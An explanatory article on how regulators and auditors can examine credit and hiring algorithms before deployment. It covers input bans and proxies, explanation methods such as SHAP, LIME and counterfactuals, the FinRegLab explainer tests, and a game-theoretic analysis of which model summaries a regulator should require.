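# Examining algorithms before deployment: explanation tools and stress tests

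## What can be examined before an algorithm is deployed?

Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a medical test, a job interview or release before trial. Most of these algorithms make a prediction about a person, such as how likely an applicant is to repay. The builders decide how the algorithm makes this prediction before it is used on real people. A regulator or auditor can therefore examine the algorithm in advance, by describing how it uses its inputs or by running it on chosen cases.

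### From past loans to a lending model

A lender that wants to predict default, meaning failure to repay, starts with its records of past borrowers. These records, called the training data, are like a spreadsheet with one row per borrower. The columns hold income, debts, credit score and so on, and one column records whether the borrower defaulted. A training program searches a very large set of possible formulas for one that predicts the default column well from the others. That formula is the model, a fixed rule that turns facts about a new applicant into a score, here a probability of default.

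A model can closely fit old records by matching chance patterns in them, and then predict badly for new borrowers. So the lender tests the model on borrowers whose records it kept out of training. If the lender is satisfied with the results, it converts the score into an approval or an interest rate and deploys the model, that is, starts using it on real applicants. Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), followed these steps with a simulated mortgage lender. They trained a model on two thousand clients, with about fifty variables each, and tested it on two thousand more.

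*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms. The "trainer" takes in data and produces the "screener", the model just described, which scores people. Human judgement enters mostly through the trainer, because somebody chooses which past borrowers to include, which outcome to predict and which columns of data to make available. A lender's past refusals also affect what any new model can learn, because the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved.

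### Why a loan officer cannot be tested in advance

Around 2008, plaintiffs in a series of American cases argued that Black and Hispanic borrowers were paying more for mortgages than other customers, even after allowing for the "par rate", the base price that the lender set. Brokers could add to that rate and had incentives to do so. They generally knew each customer's race because they met face to face. Nobody could establish whether brokers based their prices directly on race or on something correlated with it, such as neighbourhood, because no record of their reasoning existed. As Gillis and Spiess recount, the cases treated the brokers' decisions as a black box and focused instead on the lender's policy of giving brokers discretion.

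Questioning the brokers would not have settled much. People lie, and Kleinberg and colleagues add that people often do not know why they made a choice. A manager who cannot fully explain a decision can hardly say whether it would have been different if the applicant had been of another race.

Researchers can test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers fake applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. This is strong evidence about employers on average, but it can't establish with certainty whether any single decision was discriminatory. The researchers could collect it only because those employers were already hiring.

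An examiner can test a model cheaply before anyone applies by entering an applicant's details, noting the score, changing one fact and entering the details again. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers built 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real records, varied race and credit score, and submitted them to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They found measurable racial disparities in its lending decisions.

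Examiners need to run a model because they usually can't tell what it will do by reading it. Kleinberg and colleagues write, "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." They call predicting its behaviour from the code a mathematical impossibility. That is true of computer programs in general, though not of every model a lender might use. Anybody can see how a scorecard with five weights will behave by reading it. But the credit model that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) built for their experiments in *Unpacking the Black Box* combines many decision trees over more than 500 variables, so in practice an examiner would have to run it.

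The advantage over human discretion depends on the examiner having access to fixed, stored copies of the model, the training program and the training data. Web search and online advertising systems often don't meet this condition, because they train constantly on new data and the company may not keep a snapshot of what was running at a given moment. Staff who can override the score also reintroduce discretion, although a good log will at least show where they overrode it.

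### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A model's life has three stages: before training, after training but before deployment (use on real people), and after deployment. Human decision-making mostly lacks the second stage, because there is often no full description of how a loan officer, for example, will decide until the officer has made the decisions.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) uses these stages to distinguish rule timing from scrutiny timing. Rule timing is the stage whose conduct or result a legal rule governs, and scrutiny timing is the stage at which someone checks whether the firm obeyed. The check can happen at the stage the rule governs or later, but not earlier, because nobody can inspect a model before it exists. This leaves six combinations of rule timing and scrutiny timing.

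| Rule timing | Scrutiny timing | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | A rule bars race as an input. A licensing office reviews the lender's planned variables before training starts. |
| Before training | Before deployment | The same ban applies. An examiner confirms from the finished model's documentation that race is not an input. |
| Before training | After deployment | The same ban applies. The regulator checks the inputs only once real approvals show a wide racial gap. |
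| Before deployment | Before deployment | A rule limits how far a trained model's predictions may differ between groups. The lender must show compliance before using the model. |
| Before deployment | After deployment | The same limit applies. The regulator goes back to the stored model only after a gap appears among real borrowers. |
| After deployment | After deployment | A rule limits the gap in actual approval rates. The regulator measures it among real applicants. |

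The fifth row follows a familiar pattern in American discrimination cases, which often start from a gap in real outcomes and then depend on whether the firm had a good business reason for designing its policy that way. Evidence that appears after deployment prompts a review of a choice made before it. Checking this late saves money because the regulator inspects only the models that seem to have gone wrong, but by then some people have already been harmed.

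Another advantage of rules for the middle stage is that a regulator can examine the trained model and judge whether it was a reasonable choice given what the lender knew. Defaults depend on the lender's model, but also on who applies and how the economy changes afterward, so a regulator that punishes bad results will sometimes punish lenders for bad luck.

In practice, development and deployment overlap. Gillis and colleagues concede that repeated testing and small internal trials make it hard to say when development ends. For example, a lender that pilots a new model on a few hundred real customers has already deployed it for those customers.

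Papers in this literature use Latin labels inconsistently. Gillis and colleagues reserve "ex ante" for the time before training and call the middle stage "ex interim". Blattner and colleagues use "ex-post explanations" for descriptions of a trained model, even though a regulator can have them before deployment. In 2019, Gillis and Spiess used "ex ante" for tests of a model that already exists.

### Why the regulator and the firm may want different models

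A lender wants profit, so it values accurate prediction. Its regulator may care about accuracy too, along with other things. If they wanted the same thing, there would be little to examine beyond the lender's competence.

Fairness between groups is the most discussed of these. Disparate impact is a difference in results between protected groups, such as racial groups or men and women, that comes from a rule that does not mention group membership. Disparate treatment occurs when the decision uses membership itself or, under the definition in Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a stand-in for membership. Blattner and colleagues represent a concern with disparate impact by subtracting a penalty from the firm's expected gain, proportional to the gap between the groups' average scores. A heavier penalty moves the two sides' preferred models further apart.

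A regulator concerned with financial stability may also want a different model from the one a lender wants, even when both have the same data and neither is making a mistake. In a hypothetical example from Blattner and colleagues, a credit line secured on the applicant's home is a good sign for repayment in normal times and a bad sign in a downturn. A lender that maximises its average return will weigh the two possibilities together. A regulator worried about the downturn wants the model to count the credit line only as a warning.

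In their third case, a vendor tunes a medical screening tool to perform well on its own sample of patients, but the hospital that buys it treats a different mix of people. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is later used on. Here the mix of patients changes but the link between symptoms and disease stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. The link between inputs and outcomes can also change, as when borrowers with identical credit files default more often in a recession. Either kind of shift can make a model that looked good before deployment perform badly afterwards.

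### Why banning an input does little

The most obvious rule a regulator can impose before training is a ban on certain inputs. Such a ban is at least enforceable for a model, because a lender can guarantee that its model does not use race as an input, while nobody can prove that a human broker ignored a customer's race.

How much the guarantee achieves depends on the remaining inputs. Gillis and Spiess tested this on records of mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990, which include each applicant's race. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and compared its predicted default rates for white, Black and Hispanic applicants who were not in the training data. The predictions differed between the groups when race was an input, and much of the difference remained when it was removed. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced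 the gap but did not eliminate it.

The simulation's results warrant caution. The Boston records do not show who repaid, so the simulation generated defaults from the pattern of loan approvals and scaled them to realistic overall rates. It also assumed that race had no direct effect on default once the other characteristics were known. Given that assumption, dropping race unsurprisingly changed little. The third run is more informative because it suggests that the group difference was spread over many variables rather than concentrated in a few obvious ones.

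*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) examines a case that the Boston simulation rules out by assumption, in which ethnicity directly affects the outcomes in the training data. The paper uses real data on American mortgage decisions, with an artificial bias added against Hispanic and Latino applicants. A model trained on these decisions reproduced the bias, even though it used standard underwriting variables and had no ethnicity column.

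A model can use a forbidden input indirectly through a proxy, which is another input that correlates with it. A first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself. Several inputs can also reveal group membership together, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history. The paper measures the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the permitted inputs. If the second model predicts well, the data contains that information even without a column for it.

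Banning the proxies as well would deprive lenders of the information they most need. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes that income, debt and credit score all correlate with race, and lenders routinely use them to predict repayment. It is also hard to say what counts as a proxy. According to Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, institutions often use judgement and ad hoc statistics to sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. An average correlation can miss an input that is uninformative for most people but reveals group membership for a few.

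A fixed cut-off for identifying proxies protects small groups far less than large ones. Suppose an input counts as a proxy once one of its values makes group membership 95% likely. Sharma calculates that for a group making up half the population, that value has to be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. For a group making up 3%, it has to be about 614 times as common.

Banning race as an input can widen the gap the ban is meant to close. Suppose a credit score gives little credit for loans from finance companies, and minority borrowers use these companies more often. The score then understates how reliable those borrowers are. As Gillis and Spiess explain, a model could correct for this by giving the score less weight for minority borrowers, but only if race is among its inputs. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) calls this kind of score a "biased measurement" input.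 She distinguishes it from a "biased world" input, such as an income that is accurately recorded but low because of discrimination at work. The fallacy in the title is the belief that leaving inputs out can make an algorithm non-discriminatory.

Input bans are still useful because they are easy to check, they can protect privacy, and some people object to the use of a characteristic whatever the results. Gillis and colleagues accept that a ban makes sense when the regulator and the firm disagree about which inputs to use, or when checking anything else would cost too much. But a regulator that cares about who gets credit, and at what price, has to examine the trained model.

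### Columns and rows

Gillis and colleagues describe the two main ways of examining an algorithm before deployment in terms of the lender's spreadsheet. One is an explainer, a tool that gives a short description of a complex model, such as how much weight it puts on a few inputs. An explainer covers a few of the spreadsheet's columns, so an examiner might learn how strongly income and past defaults affect the score without following the several hundred other variables.

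A stress test runs the model on selected or invented cases, known as the test population, to find out whether the results meet a set criterion. Because the cases are chosen, an examiner might run the same thousand applicants through every lender's model and compare how much each model's results differ between groups.

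## What do explanation tools reveal about a trained model?

Suppose a lender has trained its model honestly and gives an examiner full access. The examiner runs an explainer and gets a ranked list of inputs, a few weights, or a change that would have reversed a decision. A global explainer describes the model's behaviour across a population, while a local one describes a single prediction. How much the examiner learns depends on how the explainer computes its output.

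### How five explainers work

A hypothetical lender uses a model with only two inputs: whether an applicant has made late payments, and whether they use most of their credit card limit. The model predicts a 10% risk of default for someone with neither problem, 30% with late payments only, 20% with high card use only and 60% with both. The lender refuses anyone above 35%, so it refuses only applicants with both problems. Because the model has only four possible predictions, we can understand it without an explainer and easily see what each explainer leaves out.

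**Permutation importance** is a standard way to measure how much a model relies on each input. The examiner measures the model's accuracy on past applicants, shuffles one column, such as late-payment records, among them, and measures again. A large drop in accuracy means the model relied on that column. If two columns carry nearly the same information, shuffling one may barely reduce accuracy, so an important input can look unimportant. Shuffling also creates impossible applicants, such as someone with ten years of card payments who opened their first card last year.

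**A linear surrogate** is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The examiner runs the complex model on many applicants and fits a straight-line formula to its scores, not to the record of who actually defaulted. If the four kinds of applicant in the example are equally common, the best-fitting formula starts at 5%, adds 30 points for late payments and adds 20 for high card use. It predicts 5%, 35%, 25% and 55%, each five points away from the complex model's score. That error measures the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does.

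**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a linear surrogate to the model around a single applicant. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, scores them with the model, and gives more weight in the fit to the copies closest to the original. Suppose an applicant has both late payments and high card use, and LIME uses only copies that differ in at most one input. Removing late payments takes the risk from 60% to 20%, and removing high card use takes it from 60% to 30%, so the weights are 40 and 30. If LIME counted all four kinds of applicant equally, the weights would be 30 and 20, so the explanation depends on how close the user decides a copy must be.

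**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP, a popular method, applies them to predictions. It starts from a baseline, adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. An input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of adding the inputs.

The gap between an applicant with neither problem (10%) and one with both (60%) is 50 points. The two problems can be added in either order. If late payments come first, they add 20 points and card use then adds 30. If card use comes first, it adds 10 points and late payments then add 40. Averaged over the two orders, late payments account for 30 points of the gap and card use for 20.

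The baseline is also a choice. SHAP commonly starts from the average prediction for a population and uses other people's values for the inputs it has not yet added. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 30%, and the same applicant's SHAP values become 17.5 and 12.5. Both sets of numbers are correct, but neither means much unless the examiner knows the baseline.

**A counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant would have been approved with low card use, which would have lowered the risk to 30%, or with no late payments, which would have lowered it to 20%. When a model has hundreds of inputs, a program has to search for such a change and may not find the smallest one.

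### Two models with the same Shapley values

Now compare a second model, which gives the same answers for people with neither problem or both.

| Applicant | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 10% |
| Late payments only | 30% | 40% |
| High card use only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In the second model, late payments always add 30 points and card use always adds 20, regardless of which is added first. So for a person with both problems, compared with someone who has neither, the Shapley values are again 30 and 20. But at the 35% cut-off, the first model approves a person with only late payments, while the second refuses them.

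In the first model, the two problems interact, adding 20 points more together than they do separately. The Shapley calculation splits those 20 points evenly between the inputs, so the resulting values don't show the interaction.

An examiner should therefore use Shapley values to explain one prediction, not to infer how the model treats other people. To find out how it treats people with late payments only, the examiner should run it on such a person. The surrogate's error also helps tell the two models apart, because the linear surrogate gives both models weights of 30 and 20 but misses the first by five points and fits the second exactly. Counterfactuals also distinguish them, because cutting card use would get the refused applicant approved by the first model but not by the second.

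### The list of variables can change while the predictions do not

The two-input example concerns how well a summary describes one fixed model. A different problem arises when a lender retrains its model on new data. Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from their simulated population of Boston mortgage applicants and fitted a lasso regression to each. A lasso is a linear model that drops inputs that add little to its predictions, so the list of variables it keeps looks like a ready-made explanation.

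The ten lists differed a great deal. A few of the eighty-odd variables appeared on every list, but the rest showed little pattern. The predictions changed much less. Gillis and Spiess plotted predicted default by racial group for the first three models, and the distributions looked alike.

This result also comes from simulated defaults, but the mechanism is general. When several variables carry overlapping information, small chance differences in the sample determine which one the lasso keeps. Each list accurately described its own model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a lender whose model omits a variable has stopped using the information in it, or that the listed variables cause a gap between groups.

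Gillis and Spiess therefore caution against treating a variable in the model as equivalent to the particular policy that American courts have required plaintiffs to identify as the cause of a disparity. In their simulation, the variable an examiner blamed would have depended on which sample the lender drew. They acknowledge that the ten models still give different predictions for some individuals, so the choice of model can matter to an applicant even when it hardly changes the group totals.

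### Testing explainers on credit models

In 2022 and 2023 FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, then both at Stanford, to test commercial explainers. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used American credit bureau records to build models that predict credit card default. Two fairly simple models, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and a small neural network, used a small part of the data. A larger neural network and an XGBoost model used all 652 inputs. XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers added open-source explainers.

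For the main test, the researchers picked 3,000 applicants whose default risk the XGBoost model estimated at above 10%, and treated them as refused. They used each explainer to identify four inputs behind each refusal, because US notices to refused applicants typically list about four reasons.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a prediction that depends on 652 inputs, so the researchers tested fidelity indirectly in two ways. First, they found other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs accounted for the refusal, the model should refuse those applicants too. Second, they changed the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen inputs.

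These are the average results for the complex models:

| How the four inputs were chosen | Lookalikes the model accepted | Change in predicted default risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to higher risk | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

On the lookalike test, SHAP did very well and LIME did only slightly better than chance. But two other SHAP entries ranked inputs by the size of their contribution and ignored its direction, so their lists could include inputs that had counted in the applicant's favour. For those entries, the model accepted between 15% and 24% of the lookalikes. An examiner who receives "the top four SHAP features" therefore needs to ask how the lender ranked them.

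The differences were smaller for the logistic regression, which accepted 9% of lookalikes with the better kind of SHAP ranking, 18% with LIME and 27% with random inputs. Blattner, Stark and colleagues suggest that LIME may do better on this model because it fits straight lines.

The last column of the table shows that improving the four inputs named by even the best explainer reversed only 15% of refusals. This is consistent with the lookalike result, because people who match on four inputs usually resemble each other on many related ones too, whereas changing four inputs leaves the other 648 as they were. A named input such as recent late payments is better understood as standing for a cluster of related facts about the applicant, which makes it useful for describing who gets refused but much less useful as advice. Some refused applicants were also so far above the cut-off that no four changes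 were likely to be enough.

The companies also looked for realistic steps that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, a few changes were often not enough unless they were implausibly large.

### Do different explainers agree?

When two SHAP-based entries explained the same refusal by the logistic regression, they shared an average of 2.4 of their four inputs. For the complex models, they shared an average of 1.3, or 1.8 if both used the better ranking. The LIME entries shared less than one input on average for the complex models.

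Some of that disagreement is only about labels. A complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two explainers can pick different ones. When the researchers grouped inputs by the kind of information they carried, agreement rose by a little under one input in four. (Any grouping raises agreement to some extent, since there are fewer categories left to disagree about.)

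The team also had the companies list the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between racial groups. The two complex models had the same training data, but an explainer's list for one model shared, on average, fewer than four inputs with its list for the other. This resembles what happened with the lasso regressions, except that here the inputs were the supposed sources of a disparity.

Disagreement can go further than the choice of inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, ran four explainers on one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP gave body mass index a negative weight, as if it counted against the diagnosis, and LIME gave it a positive one. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means.)

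They also object to a common way of deciding which explainer is right. Many tests alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the prediction changes. SHAP and LIME also work by altering inputs, and a tester who chooses the right alterations can give either method a perfect score. This makes SHAP's result on FinRegLab's second test somewhat less convincing. It matters less for the lookalike test, which used real applicants' data without altering it.

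Rawal and colleagues propose a method called AXE, which is close to the lookalike test. It keeps only the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar to the original person on those inputs, and checks whether the model's decisions about them match its decision about that person. The researchers chose this standard because user research suggests that a useful explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

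But AXE and FinRegLab's fidelity tests both use a calculation in place of the person. A good score means the named inputs carry information about the decision, but it doesn't establish that a bank examiner, given the list, would notice a fault in the model. To test that directly, researchers would have to plant a known fault and compare how often reviewers find it with and without the explanation.

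### Using explanations to make a model fairer

Lenders have traditionally reduced disparities by finding the inputs that contribute most to them, then dropping or altering those inputs. This uses the explanation to choose a remedy, which assumes that the inputs that contribute most to a disparity are also the right ones to change.

The FinRegLab project compared this approach with automated searches. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper under the same title, described six attempts to find fairer versions of the models. Two dropped the inputs most closely tied to the disparity, and one gave the training records different weights. The other three used automated searches. One of these trained the model both to predict accurately and to keep the gap between groups small, and varied the balance between these goals to produce a range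 of models. Another added a technique called adversarial debiasing. The third tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using race, and a separate team then checked the resulting models for disparities.

For the XGBoost model, the automated searches worked clearly better than dropping inputs. With a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the original versions approved about 56% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. The fairest models from the three automated searches raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and the rate for white applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points, respectively. Of the two attempts at dropping inputs, one narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap.

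The automated searches also approved more minority applicants who went on to default, raising that error rate by 7, 8 and 16 points. A regulator might consider this tradeoff good or bad for the lender or for borrowers who can't repay.

The difference probably arises because the retrained model can recover most of the deleted information from the remaining inputs, which is also why input bans have a weak effect. An automated search, however, can adjust the whole model at once. Its advantage held up fairly well when the researchers tested the models on new applicants, about 30% of whom were Black or Hispanic, up from roughly 20%.

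The comparison was somewhat uneven. Some of the automated searches directly targeted a measure of disparity, and the researchers suspect that each did best on the measure it targeted. Dropping inputs sometimes worked for the logistic regression, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped inputs with others. The data provider had also hidden the names of some inputs, so the companies could not use much lending expertise in deciding what to drop. The models were built with standard software, without the rounds of revision that a lender would carry out. The result is good evidence against mechanically deleting the inputs at the top of a list, but weaker evidence about how well a skilled analyst would do using the list as a starting point.

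### When does a local explanation add anything?

FinRegLab measured how explainers performed on particular models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically what an explanation guarantees about a model the examiner knows little about. The analysis covers models that use tabular data, and language models need separate treatment.

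Their definition begins with what the examiner already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. Many trees fit that description. Fewer also fit the model's prediction for one applicant, and the explanation may narrow them further. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, it rules out at least one way that the trees that fit the prediction could score a random sample of other people. This requirement is weak enough that an explanation could meet it and still be of almost no practical use.

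For decision trees of unlimited depth, one applicant's SHAP values rule out nothing about how the model scores any other thousand people. (A tree's depth is the maximum number of yes-or-no tests it can apply in a row.) The SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for real or invented people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the thousand within a tiny range of values and give each of them any score without changing the average or those predictions. Explaining more applicants doesn't help, as long as the number is finite.

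If the examiner knows that the tree has at most, say, six levels, SHAP values become informative. Such a tree can produce at most 64 different outputs, and it can't be rearranged around every person separately.

A counterfactual explanation reveals more about a model when it is guaranteed to give the nearest point at which the decision changes. Everyone closer to the applicant than that point must then get the same decision as the applicant, so the explanation provides information about other people. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby change and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Without that guarantee, an explanation reveals the decision at one more point and, for an unrestricted model, nothing else.

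The two-input example has the same structure. If the examiner knows that the model simply adds points for each problem, they can work out all four predictions from a start of 10% and Shapley values of 30 and 20. Without that knowledge, the same explanation fits both models in the table.

These theorems concern what an examiner can rule out with certainty when any tree is possible, however strange, so SHAP may still be useful on a real lender's model. FinRegLab's models refused 96% of the lookalikes that the best SHAP rankings picked out, so those models were evidently regular enough for the explanation to apply to similar people. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a rough guide for finding bugs or exploring data, and they leave open whether explanations that can't establish a conclusion with certainty might still support a probabilistic one. An examiner should check whether the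 model in question is this regular by running it on people similar to the applicant.

### Short explanations and their errors

An examiner might try to avoid these problems with a global explanation, which covers everyone. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats such an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. It measures the complexity of each model by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

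Under this definition, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it were always correct, it would be a shorter program for the model, which contradicts the definition.

The theorem doesn't establish how large an explanation's errors will be or whom they will affect. They could occur for a combination of inputs that no applicant will ever have, or for a small group that a regulator cares about. Rao also gives bounds for functions whose output can't change too abruptly. For these, the length of explanation needed to reach a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. A lender's model may be much easier to summarise than the hardest function with the same number of inputs, particularly if most of its inputs have little effect on its output.

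The first model in the example shows the trade-off on a small scale. Its two-weight linear surrogate was five points off for everybody. Adding a third term, 20 extra points for having both problems, makes the surrogate exact. The full formula is then 10, plus 20 for late payments, plus 10 for card use, plus 20 for both. This is easy with two inputs, but 652 inputs have 212,226 possible pairs, before counting groups of three.

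Rao also proves that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate within its region. An examiner who uses a local explanation has to know where that region ends. Rao concludes from the theorems that no regulatory scheme can combine unlimited model capability, explanations that humans can follow, and negligible error in those explanations. A regulator that demands a short explanation should therefore say how much error it will tolerate, and for which applicants.

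### Should lenders use simpler models instead?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop using after-the-fact explainers for important decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). The alternative is a model that needs no explainer, such as a short scorecard, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent the model.

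The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well, and FinRegLab's results partly support this. Its complex models were generally more accurate than the simple ones and did better on measures of disparity. They also performed about as well when the mix of applicants changed, although some lenders report the opposite from experience.

This evidence against Rudin is weaker than it first appears. The simple models had far fewer inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a simpler form. The researchers also did not set out to assess models designed to be easy to interpret, and a carefully built one might do better than a quick logistic regression. The advantage on disparity also doesn't appear at every cut-off. At 20% predicted risk, the original logistic and XGBoost models approved almost the same share of minority applicants, 56% to 58%.

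A simple form doesn't always make a model easy to understand. Some models add up a separate curve for each input, with no interactions, and SHAP recovers the contribution of each curve exactly. But Günther and colleagues prove that if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, SHAP values for a few applicants reveal nothing certain about how the model treats the next one. A linear model with several hundred small weights is also hard to take in, even though all the weights are visible.

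Lenders have options between a scorecard and an unrestricted model. They can limit the depth of the trees, or require the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises, so that an extra late payment never improves an applicant's score. One company in the FinRegLab project submitted an XGBoost model with the second kind of constraint. The examiner can confirm a depth limit from the stored model, and knowing the limit provides some of the background knowledge that makes a SHAP value informative. Any loss of accuracy from these limits will depend on the data, and a lender can measure it by training the model with and without them.

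## Which explanation should a regulator ask for?

A regulator that has to rely on a short explanation can still choose what the explanation describes. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner and colleagues study this choice as a game between a regulator and a firm that prefer different models. They compare allowing only models simple enough to read in full with allowing complex models but setting limits on a short summary of each.

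### The firm chooses whatever the summary leaves out

When the regulator allows complex models, it picks a few variables and sets a required weight for each. The firm can then train any model, as long as a linear surrogate fitted to the model's predictions using only those variables has the required weights. The regulator sees only the surrogate, because the full model has too many parameters to understand or because the firm wants to keep it secret.

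Blattner and colleagues solve this game exactly by assuming that the firm wants to minimize the average squared error of its predictions and can use any formula. They also assume that the regulator knows as much as the firm about how applicants' characteristics relate to outcomes, so it lacks only a full view of the model.

Let $f^F$ be the model that the firm would choose without regulation and $f^R$ the model that the regulator would choose. Let $x_S$ be an applicant's values on the summary variables, including a constant. The summary of $f^F$ has weights $\beta^F$, and the regulator requires weights $\beta^R$. Proposition 1 gives the model that the firm ends up using:

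$$\hat f(x) = \beta^R \cdot x_S + \left[\,f^F(x) - \beta^F \cdot x_S\,\right]$$

The firm takes its preferred model and replaces the straight-line part, which the summary captures, with the regulator's. The remainder, in brackets, contains everything the summary misses, such as curves, interactions and the separate influence of other variables.

The firm leaves the remainder alone because changing it would only make the predictions worse. The remainder is always uncorrelated with the regression's variables, so the firm's total error splits into two separate pieces. The regulator's weights determine one piece and the remainder determines the other.

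### An example with two facts about each applicant

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a company that lets a manager design an algorithm for scoring job applicants. The company corresponds to the regulator and the manager to the firm. Both want to predict job performance, but the company also prefers a smaller difference between men's and women's average scores.

The algorithm considers only whether the applicant has a college degree and whether their résumé has a gap. Suppose women have gaps more often than men, while degrees are equally common among women and men. The paper uses general symbols, so the numbers below are invented. Half the applicants have a degree, a fifth have a gap, and having a degree is unrelated to having a gap.

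| Applicant | Share of applicants | Manager's preferred score | Company's preferred score | Score using degree only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, no gap | 40% | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| No degree, gap | 10% | 45 | 49 | 49 |
| Degree, no gap | 40% | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| Degree, gap | 10% | 55 | 59 | 67 |

In the manager's model, a gap lowers the score by 5 points for people without a degree and by 15 for people with one, an average of 10. The company would prefer an average of 5.

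Suppose the company asks for a summary in terms of degrees. It learns that the average score is 58 and that a degree adds 18 points. The company's preferred model has the same two numbers, so the company sees nothing to correct, and the manager goes on penalising gaps.

If the company asks about gaps instead, it sees the 10-point penalty and requires that it be cut to 5. The manager's best way to comply is to add 4 points for everyone with a gap and take 1 point from everyone else, which produces exactly the scores the company wants. The manager still decides how degrees count and how degrees and gaps interact, but the two sides already agreed on those.

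### When is it better to require a simple model?

The company could also require a model that uses only the degree. It could then read the whole model and set both scores, which are in the last column of the table. However, a graduate with a gap would get 67, and the company and the manager both think that score should be under 60.

Theorem 1 compares the two policies from the regulator's side. Let $S$ be the variables in the summary and $T$ the variables that a simple model could use, and let $E$ mean the average over applicants. Allowing a complex model with a constrained summary is better for the regulator exactly when

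$$\min_{\beta} E\left[\left(f^F(x) - f^R(x) - \beta \cdot x_S\right)^2\right] \;<\; \min_{\beta} E\left[\left(f^R(x) - \beta \cdot x_T\right)^2\right]$$

The left side measures how much of the disagreement the best straight-line formula in the summary variables leaves unexplained. The disagreement is the difference between the scores the firm and the regulator would give each person. The right side measures how badly the best simple model imitates the regulator's preferred model. So the regulator should allow complexity when the disagreement is easier to describe than its own preferred model.

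In the hiring example, the degree summary captures none of the disagreement between the manager and the company. The manager's scores are too high by 1 point for four-fifths of applicants and too low by 4 points for the rest, so their average squared difference from the company's preferred scores is 4. For the degree-only model, that average is 8. The disagreement is small enough that the complex model is better for the company even with an unhelpful summary.

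Now suppose the company wants gaps to make no difference on average. The disagreement doubles, so its square rises from 4 to 16. The degree-only model is now only 4 away from what the company wants. If the company could ask only about degrees, it should require the degree-only model. With a summary about gaps, it could still get its preferred scores.

The points above apply when the firm and the regulator disagree about what score a given person should get. They may instead agree about every person but care about different populations, as with the medical screening tool whose vendor and hospital buyer have different patients. Theorem 1 also covers this case, in which both sides want the same flexible model. A model that is right for each kind of patient is right for any mix of them, so the hospital doesn't need to constrain it.

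A simplicity rule can even create a conflict in that case. Suppose the hospital forbids the tool from using a diagnosed heart condition but lets it use blood pressure. The weight on blood pressure must then partly stand in for heart conditions, and the best weight depends on how often the two occur together, which differs between the vendor's patients and the hospital's. The result holds only if the vendor's data include every kind of patient the hospital treats, and it does not account for having too few patients of some kinds. A vendor with a small sample would still have to choose whose errors matter most.

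### Describing the disagreement

The regulator also chooses the summary variables. Many explainers try to capture as much as possible of a model's overall behaviour, and Blattner and colleagues call this approach the agnostic explainer. With room for $k$ variables, it picks the set $S$ that minimises

$$\min_{\beta} E\left[\left(f^F(x) - \beta \cdot x_S\right)^2\right]$$

Theorem 2 shows that the regulator does best with a targeted explainer, which minimises

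$$\min_{\beta} E\left[\left(f^F(x) - f^R(x) - \beta \cdot x_S\right)^2\right]$$

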